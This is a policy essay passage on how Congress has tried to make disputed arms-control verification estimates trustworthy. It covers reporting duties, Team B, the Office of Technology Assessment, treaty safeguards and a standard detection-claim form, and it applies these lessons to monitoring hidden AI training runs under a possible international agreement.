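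Intelligence agencies have usually had more to fear from missing a violation than from raising a false alarm, and a recent surprise may have strengthened that incentive. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that seemed to match American ones at lower cost, which caught many national security officials off guard, according to The Washington Times (2025). DeepSeek had not hidden its model, but officials were surprised by how cheaply the company seemed to have built it. An agency that has underestimated a rival's efficiency once might be expected to assume next time that a small hidden site could do a great deal, though any such effect on later estimates is undocumented.

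## Which procedures have made disputed estimates easier to trust?

Congress has tried several ways to get better estimates than the ones advocates choose to quote, including a legal duty to report. The *Arms Control and Disarmament Act Amendments of 1977* required the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency to tell Congress how far the United States could verify each element of any significant arms control proposal it made or received. The director had to base this assessment on existing national technical means. The director also had to assume that the other side might use any concealment the proposal did not expressly prohibit, and might change its normal practices to make monitoring harder.

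These are good instructions. Reporting on each element keeps officials from describing a whole treaty with the single word "verifiable", and Congress gets the report on proposals while negotiators can still fix problems. The rule about changed practices addresses a weakness in the Senate's SALT II grades, which applied only "under current Soviet practices". But the law doesn't require the director to assume the worst case, only the concealment that a treaty permits. A treaty can therefore get a better rating by banning concealment, although a government that hides missiles would probably ignore the ban.

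Jesse Helms invoked the law in early 1988, about seven weeks after Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, at the confirmation hearing for William Burns, the nominee to head the agency. According to a newspaper clipping in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), Helms told Burns that the report on the treaty was missing. Burns agreed that the law required one and said that it was under way.

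Helms's complaint was fair, although he opposed the treaty and stood to gain from any delay. A report that arrives after the signing can inform the Senate's vote, but it is too late to help negotiators write better inspection rules. Because the law covered only national technical means, a report that followed it strictly would also have left out the inspections, which were the treaty's main innovation.

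A legal duty to report also doesn't guarantee a good report. The same act required statements on how new weapons programmes would affect arms control. Congress's auditors, the GAO, reviewed the first two sets and found neither satisfactory (*Statements That Analyze Effects Of Proposed Programs On Arms Control Need Improvement*, 1977).

*Verification of compliance*, the current law in the U.S. Code, requires the secretary of state to report on every agreement the United States has concluded. The secretary must report on a proposal only if asked by the chairman or senior minority member of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee or its House counterpart. That still lets the opposition demand an assessment before a treaty is signed. In November 1999, a month after the test ban vote, Congress deleted "adequately" from the phrase "adequately verified", so the section no longer specifies a standard.

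The law covers arms control, nonproliferation and disarmament, and a president could argue that a cap on AI training is none of these. Congress would have to add AI agreements to the law by name and set a deadline before signing. It should also keep the existing duty to report any significant loss of monitoring capacity once a treaty is in force. That duty would matter more for AI than for missiles, because a site too small to find may be able to do more every year.

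### Asking outsiders to plan the cheating

When the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reviewed SALT II in 1979, it wanted to avoid more surprises like the SS-19. The SS-N-8, a submarine-launched missile, had also surprised the United States by flying farther than expected. SALT I had allowed the Soviet Union more missile submarines than the United States because of its geographical disadvantage, but the missile's longer range reduced that disadvantage.

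The committee proposed that technical experts from outside the intelligence agencies write cheating scenarios. The agencies would tell these experts roughly what the Soviet Union probably knew about American sources and methods. Analysts would then list the warning signs that each scenario would produce. Limiting the briefing would make the scenarios more realistic, because an expert who knew every American secret would exploit gaps the Soviets didn't know about, while one who knew none might propose schemes the Soviets already knew would fail.

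The committee also wanted periodic competing analyses of important Soviet weapons that included the full range of expert opinion. The agencies would use the disagreements to decide what intelligence to collect next. This could have helped in the SS-20 dispute, where much of the gap between the estimates came from different assumptions about spare missiles. It is not publicly known whether the agencies carried out either proposal.

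Cheating scenarios would suit an AI agreement, and governments could test some of them. One team could hide 1,000 working chips somewhere in the United States while another searched for them. Like the 1988 joint experiment on nuclear yields, this would compare an estimate with a known answer. The result wouldn't transfer directly to China, where American analysts know less and have less access. The hiding team would also need engineers who build data centres, many of whom work for companies with a stake in the agreement. The team's report would help anyone planning to cheat, so the government would probably classify the most informative parts.

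### What went wrong with Team B

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence already knew that competing analysis could introduce a bias of its own. It had reviewed the best-known attempt in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978). The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, thought the agencies were underestimating Soviet missile programmes. Edward Teller, who had overstated the effect of decoupling in 1960, was one of three board members who examined the agencies' work. In 1976 the director of central intelligence, George Bush, let three outside panels, known as Team B, study the same data as the government's analysts.

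Two panels worked on technical questions, and the committee found that they had a real exchange with the analysts and contributed constructively. The panel on Soviet objectives, led by Richard Pipes of Harvard, was less successful. Its members represented only one segment of opinion, and the committee concluded that this had "predetermined" the outcome. The agencies added to the problem by sending relatively junior specialists to debate well-known authorities. Someone then leaked details to the press, where they appeared in a garbled and one-sided form.

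The senators disagreed about what this meant. Gary Hart, a Democrat, called the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, also a Democrat, thought it made sense to choose critics if the purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had been wrong. He said a similar team in 1962 might have consisted of people who had doubted the "missile gap", a Soviet lead that turned out not to exist. Malcolm Wallop, a Republican, objected that the committee could not judge the quality of two estimates while refusing to say which was right.

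Wallop had a point, but later evidence did not favour the side he was defending. The Los Angeles Times opinion piece *It's Time to Bench 'Team B'* reports that Team B expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, when it actually had 235. The piece adds that a 1989 review found the CIA's annual estimates had substantially overstated the Soviet threat. If so, Team B was pushing estimates that were already too high even higher, at least on this point.

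The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), which reprints extracts from the report, argues that analysts studied each Soviet weapon in isolation and that some habits of this kind persist. That criticism could be right even if the bomber forecast, cited in an article hostile to the report, was wrong.

Moynihan's argument is a good reason to appoint a panel of critics, but not to choose only critics who lean the same way. Adding a panel of people who thought the agencies were too alarmed would have shown how much of the result came from the choice of members. The committee recommended that future panels be broadly representative, and that estimates state the assumptions and evidence behind any disagreement.

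For an AI agreement, competing teams could help determine whether satellites can find a one-megawatt data centre. They would be much less useful for judging whether China intends to cheat, because the answer would depend heavily on who was invited. The leaders of each party could name half of every team. Many people who study AI verification want an agreement, so the teams would also need sceptics from other fields, such as customs investigators who have dealt with smuggled chips.

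### The office Congress closed

From 1972 to 1995 Congress had its own source of technical advice, the Office of Technology Assessment. A board of six senators and six representatives, equally divided by party, set its policies, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996). Congressional committees requested the studies, and the office released each one to Congress and the public at the same time, so neither party could keep an inconvenient report to itself. It produced nearly 800 of them, by the count in The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?*

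The office's 1988 study of seismic monitoring gave both sides of the test ban dispute a common unit of measurement. The office's 5-kiloton example was a cavity big enough for the Statue of Liberty, and William Leith's later chart, "The Liberty Scale", measured underground spaces in multiples of that cavity. Sykes (2000), in *False and Misleading Claims about Verification during the Senate Debate*, described the chart's use as an attempt to discredit the office's conclusions, but the shared unit at least made the chart easier to compare with those conclusions.

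Congress withdrew funding from the Office of Technology Assessment, which closed on 29 September 1995 with a full-time staff of 143, according to a notice from the office (1996). The Los Angeles Times' *Congress' Own 'Think Tank' Falls Victim to Cuts by GOP* (1995) put the saving at $22 million a year and raised the question of whether the office had mostly duplicated work available elsewhere. Other bodies did similar work on the test ban, but it came too late. The two scientific societies published their statement two days before Lott's speech, and the first National Academies study came out three years after the vote.

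Sykes thought the closure hampered technical analysis of the treaty in 1999. That is plausible, though anybody could still have used the office's 1988 calculation to check Lott's figure. Senators lacked a trusted staff to point this out during the 13-day fight. Even such a staff might not have changed the result, since by Kyl's count 34 senators had agreed to vote no before the fight began.

A similar office for AI would need engineers who understand data centres and have security clearances to see more than published research. It would also have to revise its estimates often as chips and algorithms improved. Sykes's proposal for the test ban would be a good brief for it. He wanted the CIA and other agencies to write detailed evasion scenarios for a variety of countries, say how large a violation would have to be to matter in each, and submit the findings to independent review. He pointed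 out that the United States needs stricter verification for Russia than for Paraguay.

### Does it help to start early?

David Hafemeister worked in the Senate on START, the threshold test ban and a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe. He concluded from these treaties, in *Summing Up*, that presenting technical issues early "greatly reduces their politicization" in the last stage of ratification. He wrote this before the 1999 debate, in a set of questions and answers about the comprehensive test ban.

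The threshold treaty fits his view, since the Senate approved it unanimously two years after the joint experiment. But all three treaties came to a vote under a Republican president as the Cold War was ending, so they might have passed easily anyway.

The comprehensive test ban is a harder case for him. Clinton submitted it in 1997, so senators had two years to study the technical questions. The treaty's opponents used the time best, and they gave their briefing books only to senators likely to vote no. Preparing early helped them win, but it didn't make the argument less political. That would have required both sides to have the same material and enough time to check each other's claims.

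Publicity can do harm once a treaty is in force. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) argues from the collapse of the INF Treaty that governments should raise suspicions early and, where possible, in confidence, because public disputes "can harden into fixed policy positions". This advice conflicts with John Glenn's 1979 demand that the administration tell Congress about every complaint, and it gives officials an excuse to withhold bad news. A deadline could help with both problems by letting the two governments talk privately for a fixed period before the administration has to inform the Senate. For AI the period would have to be short, because if a hidden training run takes three months, 60 days of private talks would use up most of the warning time.

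### Insurance against a wrong estimate

The Senate can also accept that an estimate may be wrong and try to limit the damage. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which still allowed underground tests, on condition that the United States adopt four "safeguards". According to the Congressional Research Service, these were an aggressive underground testing programme, modern weapons laboratories, readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere, and better monitoring. Kennedy promised the Senate's leaders that the United States would observe the safeguards, and this promise did much to win the Senate's consent.

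Only better monitoring could make an estimate of Soviet cheating more accurate. The other safeguards reduced the harm a mistaken estimate would do. The distrustful senator from the earlier example values a treaty at 10 points but expects to lose 16 from undetected cheating. If safeguards take away 1 point and halve the harm, the expected loss from cheating falls to 8 and the total loss is 9, which is less than the treaty's value. The senator can now vote for the treaty without trusting the satellites or the Soviet government any more than before.

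Such safeguards can undermine much of a treaty's purpose. The 1963 safeguards committed the United States to vigorous underground testing, which a full ban would have stopped.

Clinton attached six safeguards to the comprehensive test ban in 1995. Two concerned monitoring and intelligence. The others were meant to keep American warheads reliable without tests, preserve the laboratories, maintain the ability to resume testing, and let the president withdraw if he could no longer certify a key weapon. Critics in 1999 doubted that later governments would honour these safeguards. Henry Kissinger and two other former officials questioned whether the funding would last, and Caspar Weinberger feared that no president would actually withdraw. The record since 1963 is somewhat reassuring, because later administrations kept the earlier safeguards, although they became less prepared to resume atmospheric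 tests as the need faded.

The Senate can also write conditions into its consent, but it loses most of its leverage once it has voted. Hafemeister writes that when the executive branch produced the report on Soviet violations that the Senate had demanded when it consented to START, it dropped the president as author and cut the words "Military Significance" from the title. In 1988, by contrast, the Intelligence Committee obtained a promise of money for monitoring and an agreement on inspections before the Senate voted on the INF Treaty.

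For an AI agreement, senators could demand funds for monitoring and for defences against attacks that a hidden AI system might make possible. They could also ask the government to keep chips and trained staff ready to resume development. That is riskier, because China would see the reserve as preparation for a breakout. A better condition might require the president to lower the cap, obtain more inspection rights or leave the agreement if a yearly review found that the chance of detecting cheating had fallen below a stated figure. The Senate would have to agree on that figure before it voted.

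### A standard form for a detection claim

These procedures would work better if everyone who made a claim had to fill in the same form. The table shows the form filled in for one hidden training run of 10^26 FLOP on 10,000 H100s, which would take about 290 days at the speed assumed earlier. The two authors, their percentages and their false-alarm rates are invented for illustration, but the satellite test comes from Clymer.

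| Entry | Supporter | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Violation size | 10^26 FLOP on 10,000 H100s | The same |
| Evasion method | One undeclared building using about 13 megawatts | Ten ordinary buildings using about 1.3 megawatts each |
| Number of violations | One run | One run |
| Time allowed | Two years, until the military can use the model | 290 days, until the run ends |
| Confidence required | 80% | 95% |
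| False-alarm rate | 10 innocent buildings a year | 1,000 innocent buildings a year |
| Evidence | A satellite test found every site above 10 megawatts; the author guesses a 60% chance a year of finding the building | The same test missed all four smaller sites; the author guesses 2% a year for each building |
| Author's stake | Works for a group that campaigns for the agreement | Advises a chip maker that would lose sales |
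| **Chance of detection** | **84%** | **15%** |

If a search is equally likely to succeed at any time, and the ten buildings are independent, the results are

1 − 0.4^2 = 0.84

1 − 0.98^(10 × 290/365) ≈ 0.15.

A senator can now change one entry at a time. The supporter's figure falls from 84 to 52 percent with the opponent's deadline, and to 33 percent with the opponent's ten buildings and the original deadline. The hiding place matters more than the deadline, so the most useful witness would be an engineer who could say whether anyone can train a model across ten small, linked sites. The links would probably slow the run, which would give the searchers more time. But if a single trick hid all ten buildings, the chance of finding any would be below 15 percent.

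The confidence entry shows that the two sides also disagree about how much confidence is enough. Even if the opponent accepted everything else in the supporter's column, 84 percent would fall short of the 95 percent the opponent requires, so more satellite data on that building might not settle the disagreement. The false-alarm entry matters if the supporter claims that monitors could also find small sites. Inspectors might then have to visit 1,000 innocent buildings a year, which China would be unlikely to allow.

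The form doesn't help much when the evidence is classified, because the reader has to take the author's word for the percentage. A panel with security clearances, chosen by both parties, could check the evidence and say publicly whether it supports the percentage. But Garn and Goldwater sat on the same committee in 1979, with access to its classified study, and came to opposite conclusions about whether SALT II was verifiable.

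The form also can't settle disagreements about what the other government is like. It has no entry for the chance that China would cheat, and adding one would only record the disagreement, which has probably already affected the other entries. The supporter may have assumed one building because he doubts that Beijing would go to the trouble of using ten, while the opponent may have assumed ten because she thinks it would go to almost any trouble.
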